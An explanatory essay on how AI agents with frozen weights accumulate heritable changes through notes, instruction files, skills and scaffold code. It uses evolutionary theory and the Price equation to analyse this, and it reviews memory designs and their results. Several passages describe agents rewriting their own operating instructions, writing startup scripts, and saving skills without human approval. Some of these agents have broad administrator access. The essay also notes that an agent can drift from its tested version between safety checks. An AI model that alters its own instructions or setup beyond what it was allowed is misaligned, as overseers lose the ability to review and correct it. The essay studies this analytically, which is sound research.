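# Heritable variation through memory, prompts and scaffolds in AI agents with frozen weights

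## What can change in an AI agent whose weights are frozen?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the continuations. Developers normally release a model with its weights frozen, which means that using the model doesn't change them.

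*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for a system built on a language model that is "able to plan and take actions to execute goals over multiple iterations". Such an agent may send email, edit files or run programs. It may also behave quite differently after six months of use, even with the same weights, because its notes, instructions, tools and surrounding code are stored in files that people, and often the agent itself, can edit. Anyone who can read those files can also copy them to another agent.

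### The model and what surrounds it

A model works on the text in its context window, the limited span of text it can take in at once. The prompt is the text put in the window before the model responds, including standing instructions, the task and anything else that might help. An episode is one run of the agent from a fresh context to its end. During an episode, each message and the result of each action are added to the context, so later steps can build on earlier ones. When the episode ends, the context is lost and the weights are unchanged, so a model with no added memory or scaffold starts every episode from the same state.

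The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. The model only emits text. The scaffold builds the prompt, detects when the output requests a tool, runs the tool, feeds the result back and decides when to stop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many researchers call this a harness, and it counts prompts and memory as parts of the harness. It is clearer to use "scaffold" for the code alone and "persistent state" for everything outside the weights that outlasts an episode and shapes later ones, including the scaffold code.

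An agent with a memory then fits in one line:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the task, M(x) is the text that the scaffold retrieves from storage for that task, and the square brackets join the two into one prompt. π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is its output. (Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so strictly speaking y is a draw from a distribution that θ and the prompt fix between them.)

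Suppose the task is to book a restaurant for Friday. With nothing in storage, the model might well pick a steakhouse. If M(x) contains the sentence "The owner is vegetarian", it will probably pick something else. The task x and the weights θ are the same in both cases, but M(x) differs, so the same fixed function receives a different input and can give a different answer.

The output can also include a request to change the store. Write M_n for the store at the start of episode n, and U for whatever writing goes on during the episode:

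M_{n+1} = U(M_n, x_n, y_n)

The memory M can change from one episode to the next while the weights θ stay fixed, so behaviour in the fiftieth episode can depend on the previous forty-nine without any training. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in a working system. The saved files load at the start of a session, the model acts on the assembled context, and some of its actions update those files.

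An agent's tools and control code can be edited, as well as the text it retrieves. Ren and colleagues represent an agent as a pair, the model parameters θ and everything around them, Σ, and either can change from one version to the next. A tool determines what the model's output does in the world, so the output "run the backup script" has a different effect after someone rewrites the script. The control code determines how a task becomes a prompt and how many attempts the model gets.

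### Five carriers of change

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files, tools and a scheduler. Wang and colleagues describe it as the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with over 220,000 instances. It is a good example here because most of its state is plain text in one folder. OpenClaw's documentation page for the folder, *Agent workspace*, lists what belongs in it and what stays outside.

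| Carrier | Where OpenClaw keeps it | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | MEMORY.md, USER.md and dated files in the memory folder | The first two at the start of a session; dated notes mostly through search |
| Past episodes | Transcripts in a database outside the workspace | Through search, if the owner has enabled it |
| Instruction files | AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | At the start of every session |
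| Skills and tools | A skills folder in the workspace, plus folders outside it | A short list in the prompt; full instructions on demand |
| Scaffold code | The installed software, with its plugins and settings | Runs throughout and builds the prompt |

More parties can write **notes** than any other part of the agent. An owner can edit MEMORY.md directly or ask the agent to remember something. The agent also adds notes as it works, and a scheduled background process promotes material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk." MEMORY.md is meant for the owner's private main session, so a fact recorded only there should have no effect in a group chat. USER.md combines notes and instructions by recording facts about the user as commands ("Always", "Never", "Prefer"), within a budget of 4,000 characters. Notes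 can be copied by copying their files, and OpenClaw can also import memory files from other assistants, including Codex and Claude Code.

**Past episodes** are recorded automatically by the scaffold as each session runs, and a search can later bring passages from an old conversation into a new prompt. Unlike a note, which keeps only what somebody thought worth keeping, a transcript preserves what happened, including errors. Transcripts are harder to copy than notes, though, because they are stored in a database outside the workspace folder.

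**Instruction files** hold standing rules (AGENTS.md) and persona, tone and boundaries (SOUL.md). Owners start from templates, and both owners and agents edit the files. Shapira and colleagues, who ran OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks, point out that an agent can modify all these files, including its own operating instructions. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* encourages this with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and the only condition is that the agent tell the user about a change. Because these files load in every session, an edit prompted by one task also affects unrelated tasks. If a file exceeds a cap, 20,000 characters by default, the scaffold shortens the copy it puts in the prompt but leaves the original on disk intact.

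An instruction file can also control when other carriers load. In the February 2026 version that Shapira and colleagues examined, the agent seems to have loaded its daily notes at the start of a session only because the default AGENTS.md told it to read them, though the researchers could not confirm this from the source code. If they are right, deleting that one instruction would have made new sessions start without the recent notes. The agent could still have found them by using its memory search tool.

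**Skills** are saved procedures for getting something done with **tools**, which are functions the model can call, such as running a command or sending mail. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions and sometimes scripts. People write skills by hand and share them through ClawHub, a public registry. OpenClaw's *Skills* describes the registry and warns users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code. Agents also write skills. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by the Northeastern University group behind some of these deployments, describes an agent that added to its own setup. After a restart wiped out the libraries its browser needed, the agent reinstalled them and wrote a startup script so that the failure would not recur.

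Wang and colleagues point out that such scripts, unlike text files, can run directly on the host machine without passing through the model. An edit to a script can therefore change what an agent does without changing anything in its context window.

Under the June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a skill drafted by an agent began as a proposal, and by default a person had to approve it before the agent could make it live. Under the current version, every change takes effect immediately, and a background review that is on by default can save a new skill after a conversation in which nobody asked for one. The system saves the previous version before each change so that an owner can undo it. Learned skills are stored outside the workspace, in a directory that belongs to one agent, so copying the workspace does not copy them.

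**Scaffold code** is easy to overlook because none of it has to appear in the prompt. OpenClaw's developers write it and distribute it in releases. Owners can alter it through settings, plugins and hooks, which are small pieces of code that run at set moments. OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives the example of a hook that swaps SOUL.md for another persona while the prompt is being built. An agent with broad enough access to its machine could also reach the code, and Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights. The code is copied by installation, so one release can change many agents at once. The move from approving skills to applying them immediately was such a change, and it altered how agents on default settings accumulate procedures, whichever model they used.

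Wang and colleagues sort the workspace differently, by function, into capability (skills), identity (the instruction files and USER.md) and knowledge (MEMORY.md). These categories suit their study of what an attacker can corrupt, but they leave out the scaffold code, which matters more when asking what can change by any route.

### One line, from an episode to a clone

Suppose an agent manages a small firm's invoices. The owner asks it to clear out duplicates, and it deletes a file that the accountant needed. The owner complains. Under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, an agent that learns a lesson should update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill. So the model outputs a request to edit AGENTS.md, and the scaffold carries it out, adding the line "Move duplicate invoices to the archive folder; never delete them." When the episode ends, its context disappears.

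Two weeks later the owner mentions that the invoices are a mess again. The new context doesn't include the earlier complaint, but it does include AGENTS.md, which the scaffold has read from disk and placed in the prompt, so the agent moves the duplicates to the archive. OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* describes this arrangement to the agent: "You are a fresh instance each session; continuity lives in these files."

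Suppose a colleague in another office wants the same assistant. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private repository under git, a program that records successive versions of files, which makes the agent easy to clone. The colleague copies the repository to her own machine, points the new agent's configuration at the folder, and starts it. The line about invoices is in the new agent's prompt from its first episode, although this agent has never deleted an invoice. Unless she copied the database separately, it also lacks the transcript of the episode in which the first agent deleted one, so it has no record of why the rule was written.

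The two copies can then diverge. The colleague may delete the line as pointless, or her agent may reword it, and any later clone of her workspace starts from her version. Whether this makes the agents a lineage in the evolutionary sense depends on criteria beyond copying. The text can also move to another framework. Nous Research's *Openclaw Migration*, an add-on for the rival framework Hermes Agent, imports an OpenClaw user's memories, SOUL.md and skills and reports anything it could not transfer.

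The line can also fail to have its effect, either because it falls outside the part of a long file that the scaffold includes or because the model acts against it even when it is in the prompt. Because the model can do this, OpenClaw describes the safety text in its system prompt as advisory and directs owners to permissions and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment) for enforcement. Shapira and colleagues found memory across sessions "fairly unreliable" in the version they used in February 2026. As of May 2026, sub-agents, the temporary helpers that an OpenClaw agent can start, received AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md, so a rule saved only in SOUL.md did not reach them. A saved line that loads changes the input to later episodes, but experiments are needed to find out how reliably it changes the agent's behaviour.

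### Why freeze the weights?

The case for frozen weights as a restraint starts with testing, because the results developers get before release apply to one particular set of weights. If the weights changed with every conversation, the model in use would soon be one nobody had tested. Frozen weights are also easy to check by comparing two copies of the file. Freezing them completely rules out one kind of change, since nothing that happens to the agent in use can alter the function π_θ.

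Ren and colleagues describe updates to the model as slower but more stable, and changes to the parts around it as typically faster and easier to reverse. An owner can read a bad line in AGENTS.md and delete it, which nobody can do with a bad habit spread across the weights. The speed is a concern, though, because an agent can rewrite its own instructions many times between safety tests.

The argument from testing also has a gap. A safety test samples π_θ only at the prompts the testers thought to try. Months of notes, rules and skills change an agent's prompts to ones the testers may never have tried, and a clone starts with those prompts. Even if the weights are frozen and the tests are sound, it remains an open question how much this restrains an agent that inherits everything else.

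## When does an agent's stored state count as heritable variation?

The cloned invoice agent started with a rule that it had never learned. That is inheritance in the everyday sense, but biologists ask for more before they speak of evolution. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
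- Differential reproduction: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents.

Lewontin's version of the last condition was stricter. It required parents' and offspring's fitness to be correlated, so that prolific parents tend to have prolific offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that evolution doesn't require this. If tall individuals have more offspring this year and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on reproduction after that.

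None of the conditions requires genes. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well through cultural inheritance. He also described test-tube experiments in which strands of RNA evolved even though the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied them, so an agent's files can meet the conditions even if a person or a program has to copy them. Godfrey-Smith relaxes the conditions further. He allows deliberate variation and inexact copying, as long as offspring are more like their parents than like a random member of the parents' generation. His definition also doesn't distinguish selection by a breeder from natural selection, although that distinction matters a good deal in the dispute over whether AI agents evolve.

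### The five carriers against the three conditions

Frozen weights don't meet the first condition. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observes that a model which copies its own weight file replicates but can't evolve, because every copy is identical. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) claims more broadly that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", since a model is a single monolithic entity. That seems right about one frozen model, but it doesn't follow for agents, because a thousand agents on the same weights can each have a different instruction file.

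| Carrier | Do agents differ in it? | Does a copy carry the difference? | Can some versions get more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Yes, soon after first use | Yes, if someone clones or exports the files | Yes, if people clone some agents more than others |
| Past episodes | Yes, no two histories match | Seldom, because the database stays behind | Hardly |
| Instruction files | Yes, once anyone edits the template | Yes, with the workspace | Yes, through clones and shared templates |
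| Skills and tools | Yes | Yes, singly or with the agent | Yes, through a public registry |
| Scaffold code | Little, within one release | Yes, almost perfectly | Yes, between rival versions and plugins |

Skills fit the conditions best. A registry can spread one skill to thousands of agents while another gets no downloads, without anyone cloning a whole agent. Transcripts of past episodes fit worst, since they vary enormously but are rarely copied from one agent to another. Installation, by contrast, copies scaffold code so accurately that it barely varies among agents on the same release.

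Copying errors are also more likely to break code than prose. Hintze had a small language model write out, from memory, the program that would train its successor. Over three generations, 43 of 60 copies were exact, and the errors in the other 17 all broke the program. Hintze then added comments to the program, which a computer ignores. An error in one comment changed "ever" to "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. A note with a garbled word would probably still load, and the model might well still understand it.

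The table covers only whether the files differ and get copied. A stored line that never reaches the prompt could meet every condition as text without changing what any agent does, so the resemblance has to be measured in behaviour.

### Measuring heritability in clones

Heritability is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's:

h = Cov(z′, z) / Var(z)

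Here z is the parent's trait and z′ is the trait's average among that parent's offspring. The variance, Var(z), measures how much the parents differ, and the covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If two parents differ by ten points, their offspring differ by ten points when the slope is 1 and by five when it is 0.5. Godfrey-Smith prefers this definition to one based on genetic variance because it requires no assumptions about how inheritance works, which also makes it usable for files.

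To test whether the habit of acting without asking permission is heritable, a researcher could take thirty agents with the same frozen weights and different saved files, and count how often each one acts without asking on the same hundred tasks. She could then copy each agent five times, start every copy in a fresh context, repeat the tasks and fit the line. The weights can't create a slope on their own because they are the same for every agent. If the files were also the same, the agents wouldn't truly differ and there would be no heritability to estimate.

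If each clone goes to work for its parent's owner, the owner may teach both the same habit, so the researcher should assign clones to owners at random. Model output is partly random, so a hundred tasks give only a rough figure for each parent, and that noise flattens the slope. Repeating the tasks would show how large the noise is.

Copying by rewriting needs a further control, which Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) supply in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*. Their agents played a negotiation game, shared one frozen model and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). To make a child, the researchers combined one agent's prompt with sample replies from a second agent, the donor, and asked for a child that took a set fraction of its behaviour from the donor. They then placed the child's behaviour on a scale where the first agent was 0 and the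 donor was 1.

When a model rewrote the whole prompt with instructions to take nothing from the donor, the median child still landed at 0.30. With the donor's replies removed altogether, it landed at 0.39. Paraphrasing alone had moved the children towards a donor from which they inherited nothing. Measured from the zero-request baseline, a request for 30% moved the rewritten children by a median of only 0.10. Another method kept the original prompt and appended short rules drawn from the donor's replies, and this moved them by 0.33. (The size of the request made no difference to the appended rules, since asking for 15% also gave 0.33.)

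Chong and colleagues then ran selection for 40 generations. All three populations that used appended rules finished with an average above the best starting prompt, while none of the three that used free rewriting did. The results come from one small model and one game, but they suggest that selecting good parents achieves little if copying loses what made them good.

### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price found a way to separate the effect of choosing parents from the effect of copying them:

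w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

For each parent, z is the value of the trait and w is the number of copies it leaves. Δz is the average trait value of those copies minus the parent's. A bar and E both mean a population average. Cov(w, z), the selection term, is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies. E(wΔz), the transmission bias, is the change from the copying step, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

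Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that this is an exact identity, and the derivation is short. The average among the copies is E(wz′)/w̄, and z′ is z + Δz. So

w̄Δz̄ = E(wz′) − w̄z̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] + E(wΔz)

and the expression in square brackets is the covariance.

Take two equally common prompts. Agents with prompt A act without asking permission 20% of the time, and agents with prompt B do so 40% of the time, for an average of 30%. Prompt A leaves one copy and prompt B leaves three. A model rewrites each copy as it makes it, and every rewrite adds 5 percentage points. The average number of copies, w̄, is 2, and the terms (in percentage points) are:

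Cov(w, z) = (1 × 20 + 3 × 40)/2 − 2 × 30 = 10

E(wΔz) = (1 × 5 + 3 × 5)/2 = 10

Δz̄ = (10 + 10)/2 = 10

A direct count gives the same result. One prompt is now at 25% and three are at 45%, so the average is 40%. Selection and transmission bias each account for half of the rise. The average would have reached only 35% with exact copying, or if both prompts had left two copies and the rewriting had continued as before. Someone who wanted to stop the rise would therefore have to examine both the rewriting and whoever prefers prompt B.

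The bias doesn't show up in heritability. The parents differ by 20 points and so do their copies, which gives a slope of 1, and the extra 5 points raise the whole line without changing its slope. Selection and the bias can also cancel. If each rewrite had removed 5 points instead, the copies would stand at 15% and 35%, and the average would still be 30%. Godfrey-Smith gives an example of this from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a trait has a heritability of 0.74 and fitter individuals have more of it, yet the population stays exactly the same. A steady average is therefore poor evidence that there is no selection.

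Critics call the equation an empty tautology. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that it predicts nothing by itself but defends it as a definition of selection. For agents, it is mainly useful as bookkeeping, because experimenters can measure each term. For instance, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included populations in which chance decided which prompts survived, to isolate the effect of rewriting. The covariance also includes luck. If prompt B's three copies were an accident, the "selection" half of the rise is really random drift. To correct for this, Gardner uses the expected number of copies instead of the actual number.

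### Passing on what an agent has learned

An agent that saves a lesson in AGENTS.md passes it on to any clone. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals inherited traits their parents had acquired. In the standard picture of Darwinian evolution, individuals don't genetically pass on what they learn in life.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the speed of three kinds of evolution. Each individual inherits a probability f of choosing one of two actions. The best value of f equals the chance p that this action succeeds, and p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best value, and the rest are stuck at 0.4.

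Under Darwinian evolution nobody's behaviour changes, so the population has to wait for the rare lineage to outgrow the others. Under Lamarckian evolution the others also learn, and each generation passes on a value that is a fraction λ closer to the best one:

f_{t+1} = f_t + λ(p − f_t)

Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.1. This parameter covers both how much an individual learns and how faithfully it passes on what it learned. Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. The agent decides how many variants of its behaviour to produce, and an outside evaluator picks the best. In the example, each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

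Lo and Zhao measured how many generations it took for the growth lost to bad behaviour to fall to 1% of its starting level. Darwinian evolution took about 145 generations, Lamarckian evolution took 22, and agent-directed evolution took 6.2 with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

The exact numbers are weak evidence because the model has no mutation, which handicaps the Darwinian case, and assumes that learning and search always move in the right direction. The structural difference is more convincing. If no individual starts with the right behaviour, selection has nothing to spread, but a lineage that inherits learning can still acquire it. In the Price equation, the Darwinian population changes through the covariance term, and inherited learning adds change through E(wΔz). Biologists often omit this second term in applications, but it may be the larger one for agents that rewrite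 their own files.

Agents can also adapt faster to the wrong target. When Lo and Zhao gave the evaluator a mistaken target, the agent's lineage settled on it, and more variants only made it settle sooner. Selection on real outcomes eventually corrected the population, but only because a lineage with the right behaviour still existed. The correction was slowest when the mistaken target was close to the right one.

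Their agent controls only how much it searches. An agent with a memory also chooses what to write down. After deleting the accountant's file, the invoice agent could have saved "archive duplicates", "ask before deleting anything" or nothing, and a clone would have inherited something different in each case.

### What is it that reproduces?

So far the parents and offspring have been whole agents or their prompts, but the conditions apply to anything that varies and gets copied. Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a new evolutionary unit needs its own parent–offspring map, a reliable way for one such unit to give rise to others. Several parts of an agent could have such a map.

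If the unit is the agent copy, a birth is a cloning, and a generation may last months. A memory store can reproduce separately, since a user can import it into a rival framework without the rest of the agent, and a generation lasts from one export to the next. If the unit is a single skill, a birth is a download or an edited version, and there could be several generations in a week. The whole package of model, scaffold and files reproduces when a company redeploys it, so a generation is more like a product release. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes whole trained models as its units and treats training as development within one lifetime. Rainey speculates about a still larger unit, a business that stores its routines in portable AI systems, so that someone can copy it to a new site and staff it with new people.

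The choice affects more than the length of a generation. Suppose 100 agents each have one skill for filing invoices. One agent has version A and 99 have version B. If 50 agents replace B with A over a month, A's share rises from 1% to 51%.

If the units are agents, each has one successor, itself, because nobody cloned or deleted any. Every w is 1, the covariance is zero, and the whole rise of 50 points is transmission bias. If the units are copies of the skill, the one copy of A has become 51, while the 50 copies of B have left none. No copy changed as it spread, so transmission bias is zero and the whole rise is selection. Both counts are correct, so how much of the rise is due to selection depends on the unit chosen.

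The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a related distinction in biology between replicators, which get copied, and interactors, whose dealings with the world determine how often that copying happens. The skill file would be a replicator, and the agent that uses it to file invoices would be an interactor. For safety questions, the agent is usually the more natural unit because it sends the email or deletes the file. But counting only agents would miss the selection among skills in the example.

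An agent can also inherit from several ancestors at once. It might take its instructions from a colleague's agent and its skills from six strangers. Frank's version of the equation allows for this by assigning each ancestor a fraction of the descendant. Generations also overlap, because a parent normally keeps running after someone clones it. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* handles this overlap by counting a surviving parent as one of its own offspring.

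The speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Both types leave two offspring per individual, but A's population doubles each day while B's grows by a factor of about 1.41. Comparing skills only by how many copies each one eventually leaves could miss this kind of difference in growth rate.

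### Within an episode, across episodes and across agents

Later agents can inherit a change in behaviour only if something saves it. The invoice agent may stop deleting files as soon as its owner complains, and people sometimes say that such an agent "evolved", but if nothing saves the lesson, the agent has only changed its behaviour during that conversation.

Saving a lesson to an agent's files makes the change last, but a single agent still isn't a population. Rainey describes AI systems that accumulate changes in this way as showing "persistence without descent". The agent's files at the start of one episode have one successor, the files at the start of the next. Because the number of copies doesn't vary, all the change is in the transmission term of the Price equation.

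That change can still be large, because each edit starts from the last one. In *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote prompts to improve their scores. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and the same kind of feedback, the prompts averaged 0.98 over five tasks when each rewrite started from the parent prompt, and 0.64 when each started again from the original. An agent could drift a long way from its approved version like this without any competition between agents. (Notes inside its memory store might compete, if it keeps some and deletes others, but that is selection among notes.)

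Selection between lineages of agents requires several agents with different inherited files, and some of those agents must leave more copies than others. If a company gives a thousand employees the same approved workspace, the files are inherited but at first there is no variation among them. Shutting down bad agents raises the average quality of the agents, but Godfrey-Smith regards such culling without reproduction as only a fragment of evolution by natural selection. Shanahan (1990) partly disagrees, arguing in *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection* that a unit of selection need not be defined by heritability. On that view, an owner who shuts down bad agents is selecting among them even if none is ever copied.

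An investigator can often tell these cases apart. If an odd behaviour disappears in a fresh episode, it was probably only in the context. If it persists but disappears when the investigator restores the agent's earlier files, the agent had saved it. To tell whether selection has spread it, she would have to trace which other agents inherited the change and check whether versions with it have left more copies than versions without it.

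## How do notes and stored experience carry learning between episodes?

An agent with frozen weights learns from one episode to the next by changing its memory store, the files or database where it keeps notes and past experience. Most memory designs follow the same cycle. The scaffold records a run, the model extracts a lesson, and the scaffold stores the lesson and retrieves it for a later task. Occasionally the agent or a background process merges, rewrites or deletes the stored entries. Two agents with the same weights can diverge at any of these steps, and a clone inherits any differences saved in the store.

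### One lesson goes round the cycle

Recording involves the least choice. OpenClaw's scaffold, for instance, saves the whole transcript of the session in which the invoice agent deleted the accountant's file. Transcripts vary because agents' histories vary, but they may not help much by themselves. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports "zero performance benefit" on software tasks from letting agents search their old sessions, provided they had other sources of context. The result surprised the writer, whose company had built a product on the idea. (It is one team's experience, and a coding agent can usually see what earlier sessions achieved by reading the code.)

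Extraction involves much more choice. The model has to pick a lesson before it knows what later tasks will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) opens with this problem. Since model output is partly random, even two clones that heard the same complaint from the owner could save different rules.

Agents that learn the same lesson can also differ in how they store it. Suppose the store already contains the note "Delete duplicate invoices every Friday." One agent keeps this note and adds the rule about archiving, while another overwrites the note with the rule.

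A stored lesson has to reach the prompt to be used. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had saved a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test, but loaded only six memory entries, which it chose before seeing the task. Puzzles with a saved rule came back 154 times, and the agent received the right rule only 40 of those times. A clone of that agent would have inherited all the rules but used few of them.

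Consolidation determines which notes last. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* advises developers to delete files that have not been opened for a long time. Under that policy, a note lasts only if it is read from time to time, so a rule for a rare emergency could be deleted before the emergency happens.

### Four designs

Agent Workflow Memory (Zora Wang, Jiayuan Mao and colleagues, 2024) is a method for agents that operate websites. A model reads past runs and writes out the routines they share, with placeholders for details such as names and dates. In offline mode, the model does this before the agent goes into use, and the store of routines then stays fixed. An online mode keeps adding routines. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as compressing episodes into reusable rules that contain less noise than raw logs.

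ReasoningBank, which Siru Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025, updates its store of lessons during use. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and extracts short lessons from both successes and failures. The scaffold adds these to the store and retrieves the ones most similar to the next task. Because the model judges without seeing the correct answer, it can misjudge an attempt and store a wrong lesson. Lessons from early tasks also affect how the agent handles later ones, so the order of tasks matters.

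Agentic Context Engineering, published by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues in 2025, stores notes in a long playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. One model call does the task, another draws lessons from the result, and a third proposes small edits, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Its developers had seen a model lose both text and accuracy by rewriting everything at once. In one trial, a single rewrite shrank the accumulated text from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same model had scored with no accumulated text.

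Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude, the company's model, choose the form of its notes. Claude can ask to view, create, edit, insert into, delete or rename files in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries out the request. The system prompt automatically includes an instruction to look through the directory before doing anything else.

A separate process called dreaming reorganises memory between sessions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported its launch in May for Claude Managed Agents, a service on which developers can build agents. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature*, a dreaming job goes through a memory store, along with the records of as many as 100 earlier sessions if the developer includes them, and writes a fresh store without the repeated or outdated notes. The old one stays intact, so it can still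 serve as a parent for other copies. (The service also offers audit logs and rollback for its stores.)

| Design | What the store holds | When it changes | What happens to old entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, offline | Routines from past runs | Before use | They stay the same |
| ReasoningBank | Short lessons from successes and failures | After each task | They stay, and new ones join them |
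| Agentic Context Engineering | A playbook of separate entries | After feedback on a task | Small edits change some and leave the rest |
| Memory tool with dreaming | Files in any form | During and between sessions | The model can edit, replace or delete any of them |

The fixed store gives every copy the same inheritance but prevents further learning. The other three let copies diverge as soon as they start work.

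### What does memory gain?

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which announced the memory tool, reports an internal test on long search tasks. Context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window as it fills up, raised performance by 29% over the baseline. Adding the memory tool brought the gain to 39%, an improvement of about 8% over context editing alone. This isn't a clean measure of learning between episodes, because notes also help within one long task by keeping findings that editing would clear away.

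In Anthropic's November 2026 research on agent memory, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. Each question came in a new session, and only the memory directory carried over. After each answer, Claude learned the correct one and could write a note. According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, Claude Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the files.

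The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that the quality of the notes varied greatly between models. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, and more than half the time it answered without reading its memory first. Opus 5 usually saved a rule along with the evidence that the rule was right.

Instructions also affected scores. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its files first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score, but Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of their gains from memory when they were told to record only failures. A standing instruction about what to record can therefore change what an agent later learns and passes on.

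Anthropic compared the memory folders of two models after about 10,000 steps of the video game Pokémon Red. The older model, Sonnet 3.7, had written 413 files, one for each battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. The newer model, Fable 5, had ten files and four badges. Sonnet 3.7's records kept going out of date as the game changed, and it spent more and more of its time managing them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game.

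Fable 5 mostly recorded what the game wouldn't show it again, such as plans and rules it had worked out. Some of these may have been wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch an easy Pokémon, it changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded at once, and saved the new timing as a rule. One success is weak evidence that the timing mattered, but a clone would have inherited the rule either way. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have got further with the same notes.

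### When notes are wrong or out of date

A better test of what one note can do came from the same game. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east, but it wrongly noted that the building it used as a landmark was on the east side. It recorded the crossing as finished, fell down a one-way slope back to where it had come from, and concluded it had only walked too far west.

Anthropic continued the game from that point in two ways. In one continuation, a dreaming job compared the notes with the session records and corrected the location, and Claude crossed the mountain and reached the next city. In the other, the wrong note stayed, and Claude fell back three times and never reached the city. 机器之心 describes only one run of each, and dreaming may have changed other notes too. Still, the two continuations shared weights and history but differed in their files, much like two clones.

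Notes that were true when the agent wrote them can do similar damage later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of managing memory with having none, on a stream of 160 tasks in which the right tool changed partway through without warning. Append-only memory, which keeps every note in use, did well while the old tool worked. After a full reversal, the agent succeeded on 21% of tasks with append-only memory and 31% with no memory.

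Replacing each stored method with the latest successful one did no better. The agent kept trying the old tool, so it had no new success to store. A memory that records only successes can get stuck this way.

Zhou and colleagues' own system, TEPA, files notes by subject and counts later results for and against each one. When enough recent results contradict a note, the system stops retrieving it but keeps it in an archive. This raised success after the reversal to 95%. Most of the errors came in the first few tasks, before the evidence had built up.

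In another stream, append-only memory fell to 14% after a user's preferences reversed, compared with 84% for no memory. A version of TEPA that also tested notes before using them avoided this harm, reaching 87% after the reversal, but it had no measurable benefit over no memory across the whole stream.

The agents in these streams followed scripted rules, with no live model making the decisions. The figures show what happens to an agent that trusts its notes, and a model that doubted an old note would lose less. Zhou and colleagues express this as a condition under which append-only memory is worse than none:

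ξη > b

Here ξ is the probability that retrieval returns an outdated note, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit of the still-correct notes. If retrieval returns an outdated note in half of all tasks and the agent follows it 60% of the time, the loss is 30 percentage points. The correct notes have to add more than that for the memory to help overall.

A search of stored notes can often return outdated ones. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed over the years, such as which team a cyclist rode for. Similarity search, which ranks notes by how closely they match a question, put an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions. Both the old note and the new one name the cyclist, so both match "Which team does he ride for now?" about equally well.

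Sorting the top results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions. But the old version usually stayed in the results, and one of the two models Murshed tested answered worse with sorted results than with unsorted ones.

Overwriting the old note avoids this, but only if the scaffold can detect that two notes are about the same fact. When it matched notes by full name, the current fact came first for 97% of questions. With the same method, this fell to 17% when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

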